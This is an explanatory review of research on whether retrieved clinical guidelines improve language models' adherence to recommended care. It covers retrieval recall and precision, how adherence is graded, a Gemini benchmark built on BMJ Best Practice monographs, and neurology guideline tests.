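# Do retrieved clinical guidelines make language models follow them, and does the benefit hold on harder cases?

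## How retrieval supplies a guideline and how its benefit is measured

A clinical guideline is a published document that recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition. Professional societies and health authorities write them. For example, NICE, which sets standards for care in England, has one on diabetes, and the Scottish network SIGN has one on asthma. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines guidelines as recommendations meant to improve patient care, based on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. A US government glossary, the eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical practice guidelines (CPG)*, repeats this definition.

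A hospital protocol is narrower than a guideline. One institution writes it for its own staff, often as a flowchart, and NHS Scotland uses the word only for detailed plans for conditions that suit stepwise decisions. Such local documents usually start from national guidance. A treatment pathway at Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust, for instance, reflects national recommendations and adds the trust's own policies, procedures and contacts. NHS Scotland expects staff to be able to justify departing from a guideline or protocol, but both leave room for clinical discretion, so a perfect adherence score is not quite the same as perfect care.

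Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can answer clinical questions from what they learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built a RAG system that searches NICE's guidelines. The added text may not be what makes a model follow a guideline, or may fail to make it do so, because the model may already give the recommendation without it, the search may retrieve the wrong document, or the model may misapply the right one.

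Two papers from 2024 raised the question of whether supplying a guideline makes a model follow it. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) gave models built on Meta's Llama 2 the records of 2,400 real emergency patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis, and let the models request examinations, blood tests and scans until they were ready to diagnose and treat. The prompt contained instructions and the patient's history but no guideline text. No model consistently ordered every category of laboratory test that the guidelines call for (one requested pancreatic enzymes in only 56.5% of pancreatitis cases), and the models rarely recommended the operations that the most severe cases needed. In *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, Kresevic,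 Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo 20 questions, five times each, with and without a European hepatitis C guideline in the prompt. Accuracy was 43% without the guideline, 67% with its raw text, and 99% once the researchers had cleaned the text, turned its tables into lists and told the model how the document was organized.

The two papers tested different models, diseases and tasks, so the second does not show that retrieval would fix the problems found in the first. Kresevic and colleagues asked only about hepatitis C, so their test did not involve working out which guideline applied. Models have also improved since then without retrieval. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, ran an agent on more than 500 cases from the same hospital database. Its prescribing adherence to guidelines was 35 percentage points higher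 than that of board-certified physicians, although it had no step for looking guidelines up. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested a newer open model on the 2,400 cases and reached 83.8% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 54.9% for the best 2024 model when it had to gather the information itself. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), an agent obtained at least one guideline test in 98% of its appendicitis runs and 85% of its cholecystitis runs, though this is a looser standard than the one Hager and colleagues applied. A gain measured on a 2024 model is therefore a poor predictor of how much the same guideline text would help a model today.

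### One patient through the pipeline

One of the hepatitis C test questions concerns a 60-year-old woman with genotype 1a and no cirrhosis who was just prescribed twelve weeks of sofosbuvir and velpatasvir. She also takes amiodarone for an irregular heartbeat but forgot to tell her liver specialist. Taking amiodarone with sofosbuvir can slow the heart dangerously, so the right advice depends more on the guideline's material on drug interactions than on its treatment recommendations.

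In a typical system, developers convert each guideline to plain text in advance and split it into chunks of perhaps a few paragraphs. An embedding model, a smaller network trained for the purpose, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When a clinician types in a case, the same embedding model turns the description into a vector q. The software scores every chunk vector d by its cosine similarity to q, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. It copies the few highest-scoring chunks into the prompt, along with the case and an instruction to answer from the passages.

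The number of passages retrieved varies by system. *CRISS* (2026), a chatbot for staff who code cancer records, retrieves six by default. The system in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) retrieves three from a corpus of 19 entries, drawn from NICE and the reference work BMJ Best Practice, and its prompt forbids the model to invent sources. Some systems search by keyword instead of by embedding. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) compared the two methods on Brazilian guidelines and found that keyword search was better for verifying dosages and intervals, while embedding search scored higher on open-ended questions (93.3 against 88.8).

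For the woman with hepatitis C, the pipeline can fail even when it retrieves a correct passage from the correct guideline. Most of her case description concerns hepatitis C treatment, so the chunk on genotype 1a regimens may rank first and the interaction table eighth. The model then receives a passage that supports the prescription. Kresevic and colleagues avoided this by placing the whole document in the prompt instead of splitting and searching it, but they still had trouble with tables. When they gave GPT-4 the guideline's tables as images, it accurately extracted the pertinent information only 16% of the time.

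A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behavior, and changing what it learned requires retraining. Text in the prompt affects only one answer, so a hospital can swap in a new edition of a guideline overnight. Developers can also train a model on the guidelines themselves, as *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* did with a 14-billion-parameter model and official Brazilian guidelines. That model beat Google's AI Overview, which answers from web searches, by 13.4 and 8.1 points on two tests. This comparison doesn't show whether training on guidelines works better than putting the same guidelines in a prompt.

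Telling a model to follow a guideline is different from giving it the text. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* instructed two small models to follow the German cancer guideline first and a European one second, but gave them neither text, so any knowledge of the guidelines came from training. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* used a cleaner design, testing models with the case alone, the case and the guideline's name, the case and web search, and the case and the full guideline.

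### Adherence, and who judges it

Adherence is the share of a model's answers or plans that match what the reference guideline recommends for the patient. This share depends on what evaluators count as a match.

Kresevic and colleagues had two hepatologists score each answer 1 if it was completely accurate and 0 otherwise. The hepatologists didn't know which set-up had produced each answer, and they disagreed on 5% of answers. They had also written the questions, which makes the test a little less independent despite the blinding.

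Hager and colleagues turned the guidelines into a checklist of the categories of laboratory test that each disease requires, and expected at least one test from each category. For treatment, they scored only patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly and who had received the treatment in question. Excluding misdiagnosed patients can make adherence look much higher. Of 808 patients who had their appendix removed, Llama 2 Chat diagnosed 603 correctly and recommended the operation for 97.5% of those. If it recommended surgery for none of the other 205, its adherence over all 808 would be about 73%.

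A third option is to have another language model grade the plans. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) counted a plan as adherent only if the grading model gave it the top mark of four, and the model agreed with physicians on 178 of 200 plans. Simple word-overlap scores take less compute but are much worse measures. In the hepatitis C experiment, accuracy rose from 67% with the raw text to 99% with the fully prepared version, while one standard overlap score rose only from 0.334 to 0.345.

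Many studies don't examine the quality of their judges. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 health care studies. Of the 94 that used human raters, 26 reported how well the raters agreed, and of the 41 that used a model as judge, 15 reported any control for the judge's biases.

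### Measuring the gain

The unaided baseline is the model's adherence to guidelines when it is given no guideline text. The gain is the same model's adherence on the same cases with the text supplied, minus that baseline, in percentage points. In an oracle condition, the experimenter supplies the correct guideline, so a failed search cannot cause errors. When a system does search, retrieval recall is the share of cases in which it finds the guideline that applies, and retrieval precision is the share of retrieved documents that apply. If the system retrieves five guidelines and one is relevant, precision is 20%. Only 47 of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed evaluated retrieval separately from the final answer. In the others, the reported score does not show whether a wrong answer came from a failed search or a misread guideline.

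The benefit can be measured in percentage points or as the share of baseline errors that the guideline text removed, and the two measures can rank the same results differently. This happens in the hepatitis C experiment, in the step from no guideline to raw guideline text. The last two columns follow from the published accuracies.

| Type of question | Unaided | With raw guideline | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
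|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the main text (10 questions) | 62% | 86% | 24 | 63% |
| Answer in a table (5 questions) | 28% | 44% | 16 | 22% |
| Clinical scenario (5 questions) | 20% | 52% | 32 | 40% |

The clinical scenarios gained the most percentage points, but the plain text questions had the largest share of their errors removed. Points are the better measure for someone who wants to know how many more patients in a hundred would get a guideline-concordant answer, while the share of errors removed shows how much of the original problem the retrieved text fixed. Comparisons in points favor cases where the model starts low, because a baseline of 90% caps the gain at 10 points however good the retrieval is. These rows also rest on few cases. With five scenarios, one that flips from always wrong to always right moves the score by 20 points.

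### The arithmetic of a gain

A simple identity helps to keep the sources of a gain apart. It is bookkeeping introduced here, not a published result. Let r be retrieval recall and b the unaided baseline. Let h be adherence when the search finds the right guideline, and m adherence when it misses. Adherence with retrieval is then rh + (1 − r)m, and subtracting b gives

gain = r(h − b) + (1 − r)(m − b).

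Suppose baseline adherence is 60%, and adherence with retrieval is 90% when the search succeeds and 50% when it fails. If the search succeeds in 80% of cases (80% recall), the successes add 0.8 × 30 = 24 points and the failures subtract 0.2 × 10 = 2, for a gain of 22 points. The gain falls to 10 points at 50% recall and to zero at 25%. In an oracle condition, r equals 1 and the gain is h − b, which here is 30 points.

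The made-up value of m is below the baseline because a failed search usually returns the wrong guideline rather than nothing. That guideline may be a distractor, meaning text that is irrelevant to the case but may change the answer. Distractors can also lower h when the search returns the right guideline along with four wrong ones. An oracle test supplies only the right guideline, so its h may be higher than any real search could achieve.

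The identity always holds, but its two brackets may misstate the effects of retrieval because the cases where search succeeds may be easier to begin with. Suppose recall is 60% and the overall baseline b is again 60%, with 70% on cases where search succeeds and 45% on cases where it fails. If m is also 45%, then m − b is −15 points, which looks like harm from bad retrieval even though the failed searches changed nothing. Likewise, an h of 90% would suggest a benefit of 30 points when the true benefit is 20. Reporting the unaided baseline separately for each group avoids this problem.

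### Four ways for a case to be hard

Researchers who write that guidelines help more, or less, on harder cases may mean any of at least four things, each of which changes a different part of the identity. The figures below are invented to show the mechanism.

| What makes the case hard | r | b | h | m | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a routine case) | 0.9 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 9 |
| The model does not know the rule | 0.9 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 54 |
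| The presentation does not show which guideline applies | 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 76 | 3 |
| The guideline branches on several patient facts | 0.9 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 18 |
| No guideline settles the case | – | – | – | – | not defined |

If the model does not know the rule, its score without retrieval is low and the retrieved text supplies what is missing, so the gain should be large. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a multi-agent diagnostic system, attributes 62.8% of the system's zero-scoring cases to knowledge gaps of this kind, such as not knowing a 2017 update on preventing heart-valve infection. It projects, but does not measure, a modest gain of 3 to 5 points on the whole benchmark from adding guideline retrieval.

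An undifferentiated presentation is one whose symptoms could reflect many conditions. Bergamaschi and colleagues measured recall (r) of 97.3% on treatment cases, where the condition is usually known or suspected, and 56.1% on undifferentiated ones. Precision is probably lower too, because a vague case resembles many guidelines. Retrieval should therefore help less on these cases, even if the model would apply the right guideline perfectly.

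Branching guidelines are easy to find but hard to apply, which can lower h. The right recommendation may depend on kidney function, prior treatment and severity together, and a model can take the wrong branch even with the whole document in its prompt. The identity doesn't determine whether the gain is larger or smaller than for a routine case. The table shows a larger gain, but it would fall to 4.5 points if h were 55 instead of 70. The value of h also depends on how the guideline is formatted and how the model is prompted. On the hepatitis C scenarios, accuracy with the same guideline was 52% when it was supplied as raw text and 100% after reformatting and explanatory prompts.

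When no guideline settles the case, recall and adherence can't be measured, because there is no correct guideline to find or follow. Researchers can still measure whether retrieved text helps, but they need another standard of correctness. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) measures this benefit on questions that fall outside guidelines. GPT-5.2 scored 56% unaided, 77% with one report found by keyword search, and 89.8% in the oracle condition. A risk specific to guideline systems remains, because the search will still return the nearest guideline and the model may apply it.

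Real cases often combine these difficulties. An older patient with vague symptoms and failing kidneys may be hard to match to a guideline and hard to place within it, in which case a low r and a low h both reduce the gain.

### When the model's own failures define "hard"

A fifth definition counts a case as hard if the model got it wrong without help. This definition is the most convenient, but it is misleading for two reasons.

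The first is how much room the baseline leaves for improvement. Suppose that without the guideline a model scores 90% on the easier half of the cases and 30% on the harder half, and that the guideline removes half of its errors on each. Its score rises to 95% on the easier cases, a gain of 5 points, and to 65% on the harder ones, a gain of 35. Measured in points, the guideline appears to help seven times as much on the harder cases, though it removed the same share of errors in both groups.

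Regression to the mean is harder to notice and can distort the results more. Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some failures are due to chance. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving an adherent answer on each of 100 equally difficult cases, and a guideline raises that chance to 75%. The true gain is 15 points for every case. If a researcher runs the model once without the guideline and labels the failures "hard", about 40 cases get that label. Their recorded baseline is 0%, so when the model gets 75% of them right with the guideline, the apparent gain is 75 points. Rerunning those 40 cases without the guideline would have produced an apparent gain of 60 points. On the 60 "easy" cases, adherence falls from 100% to 75%, so the guideline appears to do harm.

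The same problem would arise if someone added retrieval to the system in *MDIA* and reported the improvement only on cases that had scored zero, because some of those cases would score higher on a second attempt even without retrieval. A sound test defines hard cases by something other than the outcome, such as the number of patient facts the guideline's recommendation depends on. If that isn't possible, it can select the hard cases from one run without retrieval and take the baseline from another.

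## Gemini models with 354 clinical monographs

Applying the accounting identity to a real system requires scores from the same model on the same cases unaided, with retrieval and in an oracle condition. Bergamaschi and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google Research, published such scores in November 2026 for seven of Google's Gemini models on 3,200 cases. They took their text from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians in which each article, called a monograph, covers one condition. Its editors condense the recommendations of professional societies and health authorities and add expert opinion where the evidence is scarce, so a monograph is one step removed from a clinical guideline. The main test used the 354 monographs written for US practice.

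### How the researchers made and graded the cases

Gemini 3 Flash, rather than a clinician, wrote the cases. It first converted each monograph into four kinds of structured records: conditions easily confused with the main one, diagnostic tests, complications, and a treatment tree whose branches depend on severity, other illnesses and earlier treatment. In the tree for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, one path covers an unstable patient who needs an electric shock and another covers a stable outpatient who needs drugs to control the heart rate and prevent clots. The model then wrote two to four patient descriptions from each record or path, including atypical and borderline ones, along with an answer key. Automated checks compared the results with the source text and removed any mention of a guideline. About 32,600 cases passed, and the researchers sampled 800 in each of four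 categories: differential diagnosis (working out which condition the patient has), investigations, treatment and complications.

For every case, the tested model had to return a list of possible diagnoses and a management plan. Gemini 3.8 Flash then graded the plan against the answer key on a four-point scale. A 4, the only score that counts as adherence, means the plan matches the recommendation or makes an acceptable alternative choice. A 3 means the plan is suboptimal but safe, for example because it leaves out routine monitoring. A 2 means it has a clinically significant omission without immediate risk of severe harm, and a 1 means it contains a dangerous error, such as an unsafe dose.

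The grader agreed exactly with physicians on 178 of 200 plans (89%), but a grader that passed every plan would have agreed on 79%, because the physicians gave 158 plans the top mark. Of the 42 plans that the physicians marked down, the grader passed 13. The agreement may also be inflated, because the researchers tuned the grading prompt on these same 200 plans, and the physicians were shown ratings from an earlier version of the grader to confirm or correct. Still, the overall pass rates were close (81.5% from the grader, 79% from the physicians). The same grader also scored every condition, so if it is equally lenient throughout, most of that leniency cancels out in the differences between conditions.

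### Gains for the strongest and weakest models

Each model attempted every case five times under eight conditions. Four involved no monographs: the model answered unaided, answered with web search results, merged four drafts of its own, or combined the search with the merging. In the retrieval conditions, the model received a list of the 354 titles and chose up to five that looked relevant. Software then loaded either the full monographs or excerpts, each of which was the structured record of one section, such as the treatment tree. In the oracle conditions, the researchers supplied the monograph from which the case was made, again in full or as an excerpt.

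The table shows the models with the highest and lowest unaided baseline scores. The gains and the shares of baseline errors removed are calculated from the published scores.

| Condition | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gain in points | Errors removed | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 83.1% | – | – | 71.6% | – | – |
| Web search | 83.4% | 0.3 | 2% | 71.9% | 0.3 | 1% |
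| Four drafts merged | 84.1% | 1.0 | 6% | 74.4% | 2.8 | 10% |
| Web search and four drafts | 84.6% | 1.5 | 9% | 74.5% | 2.9 | 10% |
| Retrieved monographs | 88.9% | 5.8 | 34% | 73.2% | 1.6 | 6% |
| Retrieved excerpts | 91.3% | 8.2 | 48% | 78.5% | 6.9 | 24% |
| Right monograph | 92.4% | 9.3 | 55% | 77.5% | 5.9 | 21% |
| Right excerpt | 96.2% | 13.0 | 77% | 86.1% | 14.5 | 51% |

Every form of monograph text raised the average score of all seven models. The mean gain was 5.5 points with retrieved monographs and 15.2 with the right excerpt, compared with 0.8 for web search. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that web search helped so little because the models already know US practice well.

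The weaker model had much more room to improve than the stronger one, but it gained less from full monographs. Retrieving them added 1.6 points, less than it gained from merging four of its own drafts without any new information. When given the right excerpt instead, the weaker model gained more points than the stronger one, though the excerpt removed only 51% of its errors, compared with 77% of the stronger model's.

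Room for improvement therefore doesn't determine the gain, as two models in the middle of the range show more clearly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 74.1% unaided and Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.8%. With the right monograph, Flash Lite gained 8.0 points and Flash gained 12.2. Both had the same text and about the same number of errors to fix, so the difference lies in how well each model applied the text.

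The size of these gains also depends on which ratings count as adherent. If plans rated "suboptimal but safe" counted, Gemini 3.8 Flash would start at 90.1% and gain 7.5 points from the right excerpt instead of 13.0. Dangerous errors were below 1% for every model in every condition, so the added text mostly removed omissions and second-best choices.

### Why an excerpt does better than the full monograph

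All seven models did better with an excerpt than with the full text. In the oracle conditions, the difference shrank steadily as the models got stronger, from 8.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.8 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both Flash Lite models did slightly better with excerpts they had to find themselves than with the full text of the right monograph.

Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute this to competing branches. A full monograph covers every patient subgroup, severity level and line of treatment, and most of that does not apply to any one patient. Length alone may also reduce accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded short problems with irrelevant text or blank space. When they padded 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, the small open model Llama 3.1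 8B could still recite 970 of them exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. The effect was less consistent in stronger models. With blank padding, the Gemini model in that experiment scored three to four points lower on the multiple-choice test but six to nine points higher on arithmetic word problems.

The monograph benchmark can't separate these explanations, because the excerpts differ from the monographs in length, content and format at once. It may also exaggerate the excerpts' advantage. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the cases and answer keys from the same structured records that were used as excerpts. In the oracle condition, the researchers also chose which section to supply, so a case written from a monograph's list of complications came with that list. A model given an excerpt prepared by someone who had not seen the cases would probably score below 96.2%.

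*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) provides a check that avoids this problem. It tested three small open models on 59 questions about 11 US preventive care guidelines, giving them no text, the whole guideline, or three chunks found by an ordinary search.

| Model | Unaided | Whole guideline | Retrieved chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 54% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 61% | 69% |
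| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% | 47% | 54% |

All three models did better with retrieved chunks than with the whole document, even though the search could miss the relevant passage. Qwen did slightly worse with the whole guideline than with no guideline. The questions asked for facts from the guideline, not for a patient's management plan, and the models are much weaker than current ones, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

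Shortening the source can hurt answers that depend on more than one part of it. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that supplying only the relevant parts of a patient's record generally worked better than supplying all the notes, but the full notes worked better for questions about how the patient's condition developed over time. Using an excerpt from a monograph caused a similar problem in a case of Crohn's disease with a draining fistula, an abnormal channel near the anus. Given only the excerpt on investigations, Gemini 3.8 Flash ordered every required scan and endoscopy but left out the antibiotics, which are listed only in the treatment section. It included them when given the full monograph.

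### Which cases the search fails on

When Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five titles, it included the right monograph in 97.3% of treatment cases, 88.8% of investigation cases, 88.0% of complication cases, and 56.1% of differential diagnosis cases, where presentations are often undifferentiated.

Unaided adherence was substantially higher on differential diagnosis and complications than on investigations, and treatment was the hardest category. This order is nearly the reverse of the search's reliability, which was almost perfect on treatment, where the model needed the most help, and lowest where it needed the least. If monographs turned out to add less on treatment cases than on the others, the cause would have to be a failure to apply the right text, because the search hardly ever fails there.

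The paper's main results don't show whether monographs improve adherence more or less on harder categories, such as treatment. Bergamaschi and colleagues break down adherence by category only for the unaided baseline and for web search with merged drafts, not for any condition with monograph text, although they ran the cases needed to do so.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was also tested with retrieval limits ranging from one to nine monographs. With a limit of one, adherence was 87.0%, 3.9 points above the baseline, and it levelled off from a limit of three onward. Retrieval precision fell from 58.3% with a limit of one to 19.2% with a limit of nine, even though the model did not always use the full limit (it picked 3.84 monographs on average when allowed five, and 6.22 when allowed nine). A higher limit made the model more likely to retrieve the right monograph, but the additional wrong ones offset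 most of the benefit.

These precision figures are somewhat harsh because they count every monograph except the one from which the case was written as irrelevant, even one on a closely related disease that recommends the same test. The recall figures have the same limitation. They also come from a model choosing from 354 titles, and a system that searches thousands of guideline chunks by embedding might do better or worse.

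### Checking the gain against the identity

The published scores make it possible to test the identity on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The four categories are the same size, so overall recall is the average of the four figures, about 82.6%. Adherence with the right monograph (h) is 92.4%. Suppose that a failed search costs nothing, so that m equals the baseline of 83.1%. The predicted adherence with retrieved monographs is then

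0.826 × 92.4 + 0.174 × 83.1 = 90.8%.

The observed figure is 88.9% (95% interval 88.0% to 89.8%), so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 1.9-point difference. Retrieval raised the score by 5.8 points, compared with 9.3 points when the model is given the right monograph. If failed searches did not lower the score, a search that found the right monograph 62% of the time would have been enough to produce that 5.8-point gain.

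The shortfall may have come from the two or three other monographs that the model usually received along with the right one. To explain all of it, they would have to lower h from 92.4% to 90.1%. Alternatively, the wrong monographs may have misled the model when the search missed the right one. In that case, m would have to be about 72%, almost 11 points below the baseline. That drop seems large for a model that could have ignored the text, though in separate tests outdated and foreign editions did lower adherence below the baseline.

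When the model picks only one title, precision and recall are equal, so recall in the single-monograph run was 58.3%. The identity then predicts 88.5% adherence, but the observed figure was 87.0%. Crowding can't be the only cause of the shortfall, because this 1.5-point gap occurred with only one monograph in the prompt. If misses explain the whole gap, each one lowered the chance of an adherent plan by about 3.7 points.

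The predicted score may also be off because the calculation multiplies average recall by average gain. That is accurate only if the search is equally likely to succeed on cases that benefit a lot and cases that benefit a little. Recall and gain probably both differ between categories. Suppose, for illustration, that the right monograph adds 15 points on treatment, 12 on investigations, 6 on complications and 4 on differential diagnosis. The average gain is still about 9.3 points, but the largest gains now fall where recall is best, so the predicted score rises from 90.8% to 91.3% and the shortfall grows from 1.9 to 2.4 points.

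Differences between categories could also have the opposite effect, but not by enough to remove the shortfall. The right monograph would have to add about 30 points on differential diagnosis, where the strongest models already score around 90% and can gain only about 10 points.

Differences within a category are harder to rule out. The model is most likely to pick the right title when it has already identified the disease, and in those cases it can probably give much of the right management without the monograph. The right monograph would help most when the model fails to identify the disease, which is also when the model is least likely to retrieve it. This could produce the whole shortfall even if the wrong monographs did no harm. Separate baselines for successful and failed searches would settle the question.

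The shortfall looks larger for the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, though its recall is unpublished. If it chose titles as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash did, it should have reached 76.5% with retrieved monographs, but it reached 73.2%. It obtained 27% of the gain available from full monographs and 47% of the gain available from excerpts. Long, crowded prompts may be especially hard for smaller models, which would explain this difference, although a poorer choice of titles could account for some of the loss.

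### Errors that remain with the right text

With the right monograph in the prompt, 7.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans were still non-adherent, compared with 3.8% with the right excerpt. Bergamaschi and colleagues had the same model review these failures and sort them into four patterns. No clinician checked the sorting, so the share of failures in each pattern is a rough estimate.

| Pattern of error | Right excerpt | Right monograph |
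|---|---|---|
| Omits a first-line treatment or main test | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Postpones an immediate step or underrates its urgency | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Applies the wrong subgroup rule, cutoff or contraindication | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Omits a secondary screen or supportive measure | 1.0% | 2.6% |

In a case of hypernatremia, a dangerously high level of sodium in the blood, the model omitted a main test when given the full monograph. The patient was an older adult in hospital whose sodium had risen sharply and who had developed neurological symptoms. The monograph calls for an urgent brain MRI to look for bleeding or damage to the nerve fibers' insulation. With the excerpt on complications, the model ordered urgent brain imaging and corrected the patient's fluids gradually. With the full monograph, which is mostly about fluid calculations, it managed the sodium and the high blood sugar but did not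 order the scan.

The patient in the low-back-pain case has a compressed nerve root, with measurable weakness in the foot and a reduced ankle reflex. These signs warrant an immediate MRI, and the model ordered one in most runs when it had the excerpt. With the full monograph, it usually postponed or declined the scan, applying a rule meant for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. The monograph also contains the rule that fits this patient.

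Errors over subgroups and cutoffs more than doubled with the full monograph. One patient had had joint pain from suspected Lyme disease for more than four weeks. After four weeks, the guidance restricts the confirmatory test to IgG antibodies. The model followed this rule with the excerpt, but tested for both IgG and IgM with the full text. In another case, a woman's blood counts were still falling 72 hours after a cesarean delivery. According to the monograph, a decline beyond that point rules out uncomplicated HELLP syndrome, a pregnancy complication, and suggests leukemia. The model attributed the decline to a pregnancy-related cause and never mentioned leukemia.

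The omissions in the last row of the table are milder. For a young woman with suspected autoimmune encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, the model planned the full neurological work-up and treatment but left out pelvic imaging to check for an ovarian tumor, which can trigger the disease. The grader rated this a minor deviation. The full monograph scores 3.8 points lower than the excerpt, and secondary omissions and misapplied rules together account for 2.8 of those points. None of these failures came from the search, so they are most relevant to branching guidelines.

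### Physicians who saw the model's advice

In a smaller study, nine primary care physicians worked through 200 of the generated cases, with one physician per case. For each case, the physician wrote a plan with access to ordinary references, then saw a plan from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their own. Adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Scores rose by at least one step on the four-point scale for 51 plans and fell for six.

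| Type of case | Number | Before AI advice | After AI advice | Gain in points | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic | 95 | 61% | 74% | 13 | 32% |
| Emergency or general hospital | 52 | 52% | 73% | 21 | 44% |
| Specialist | 53 | 30.2% | 60.4% | 30.2 | 43% |

The researchers grouped the cases by the kind of doctor expected to manage them, not by whether the physicians had failed, so regression to the mean is not a concern here. The advice raised scores by the most points on specialist cases. It removed about the same share of errors in specialist and emergency cases, and a smaller share in routine clinic cases.

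This evidence, however, concerns AI advice rather than retrieved guidelines, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote its plans from web search results and four merged drafts, without the monograph library. The study also had no control group of physicians who revised their plans without seeing advice, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. A trial summarized by NEJM Journal Watch randomly assigned 92 physicians to conventional resources with or without GPT-4, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better on five complex cases. That result makes a real benefit from AI advice more plausible, but GPT-4 had no set guideline to work from either.

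The AI plans alone scored 81.5% with the same grader, while the physicians reached 70.0% after reading them, so the physicians did not simply copy the plans. In one case of suspected thyroid failure, the AI plan included starting hormone treatment before any blood test had confirmed the diagnosis. The physician rejected that step but adopted a blood test from the AI plan that their own plan lacked, and ended with a better plan than either original.

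### Limits of the benchmark

Each case in the benchmark comes from a single monograph that is always in the library, although a search can fail to find it. The benchmark therefore doesn't test models on patients whom no guideline covers, and it tells us little about patients with several illnesses whose guidelines conflict. The case descriptions also include the history, examination findings and early test results that a doctor would normally have to gather. No specialist reviewed the cases individually, and the researchers found some in which it was unclear whether the task was emergency stabilization or hospital care.

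Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded its own plans. A general preference for Gemini's style would raise both the baseline score and the score with excerpts, so the gain would be mostly unchanged. A preference for the answer key's wording could inflate the gain, because the excerpts share that wording. The test also leaves out Google's larger models and all models from other companies. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested models from several developers and measured much lower adherence in multi-turn conversations, where GPT-5 scored highest at 63.2%. Its tasks and scoring are different, so the comparison gives little evidence about which models are better, but it does show how much adherence figures depend on the test.

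The scoring probably favors exhaustive answers as well. A plan loses marks for omitting a recommended test but usually not for adding an unnecessary one, and a language model can easily list twenty tests. Practicing clinicians write much less. In *WHBench* (2026), a set of women's health questions, expert answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers run from 200 to 500. Similar incentives exist in other medical benchmarks. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), physicians adapting an existing benchmark for Japan found a screening question with conflicting scoring rules. Some rewarded listing screenings for other conditions, while others penalized straying from the question.

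Bergamaschi and colleagues checked whether their grader favors wordiness. When they more than doubled the length of the plans without changing the clinical actions, 96% of the plans kept the same mark. They did not report a test in which they added unnecessary actions. That test matters more for interpreting the gain, because a model can take such actions from the lists in a monograph. Part of the improvement from 83.1% to 96.2% may therefore reflect more complete lists of tests and precautions, which do not always mean better care.

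## Tests in neurology, oral cancer, prostate screening and other specialties

The Gemini test covered hundreds of conditions, but models wrote its cases and graded the plans. Tests within one specialty are much smaller, with 44 to 130 questions or patients in the main ones. But in most of them, doctors wrote the questions and graded the answers, and the models were given text from a medical society's guideline. Some also compare how models perform on patient cases and on factual questions.

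### Patient cases and knowledge questions

Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, picked five clinically relevant points from each of 13 recent American Academy of Neurology guidelines, on subjects ranging from epilepsy and headache to brain death. They wrote two questions about each point. One asked for the knowledge directly and the other described a hypothetical patient, so the 65 cases test the same content as the 65 knowledge questions. Each system answered all 130 questions four times. Two doctors with neurological experience rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written it.

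| System | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, unaided | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, unaided | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o with the 13 guidelines | 87% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 with web search | 67% | 22% | 11% |

Five other unaided models were correct less often: GPT-4o mini (40%), Llama 3 70B (37%), Llama 3.1 Nemotron (36%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (33%) and Mixtral 8x7B (25%).

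Only GPT-4o answered both with and without the guidelines. With them, it scored 26 points higher, eliminating about two thirds of its errors. Its ratings also became more consistent, varying between runs on 15 questions instead of 33. The Llama system was not tested without web search, so its 67% does not show how much the search helped, and it was not significantly better than GPT-4o without the guidelines.

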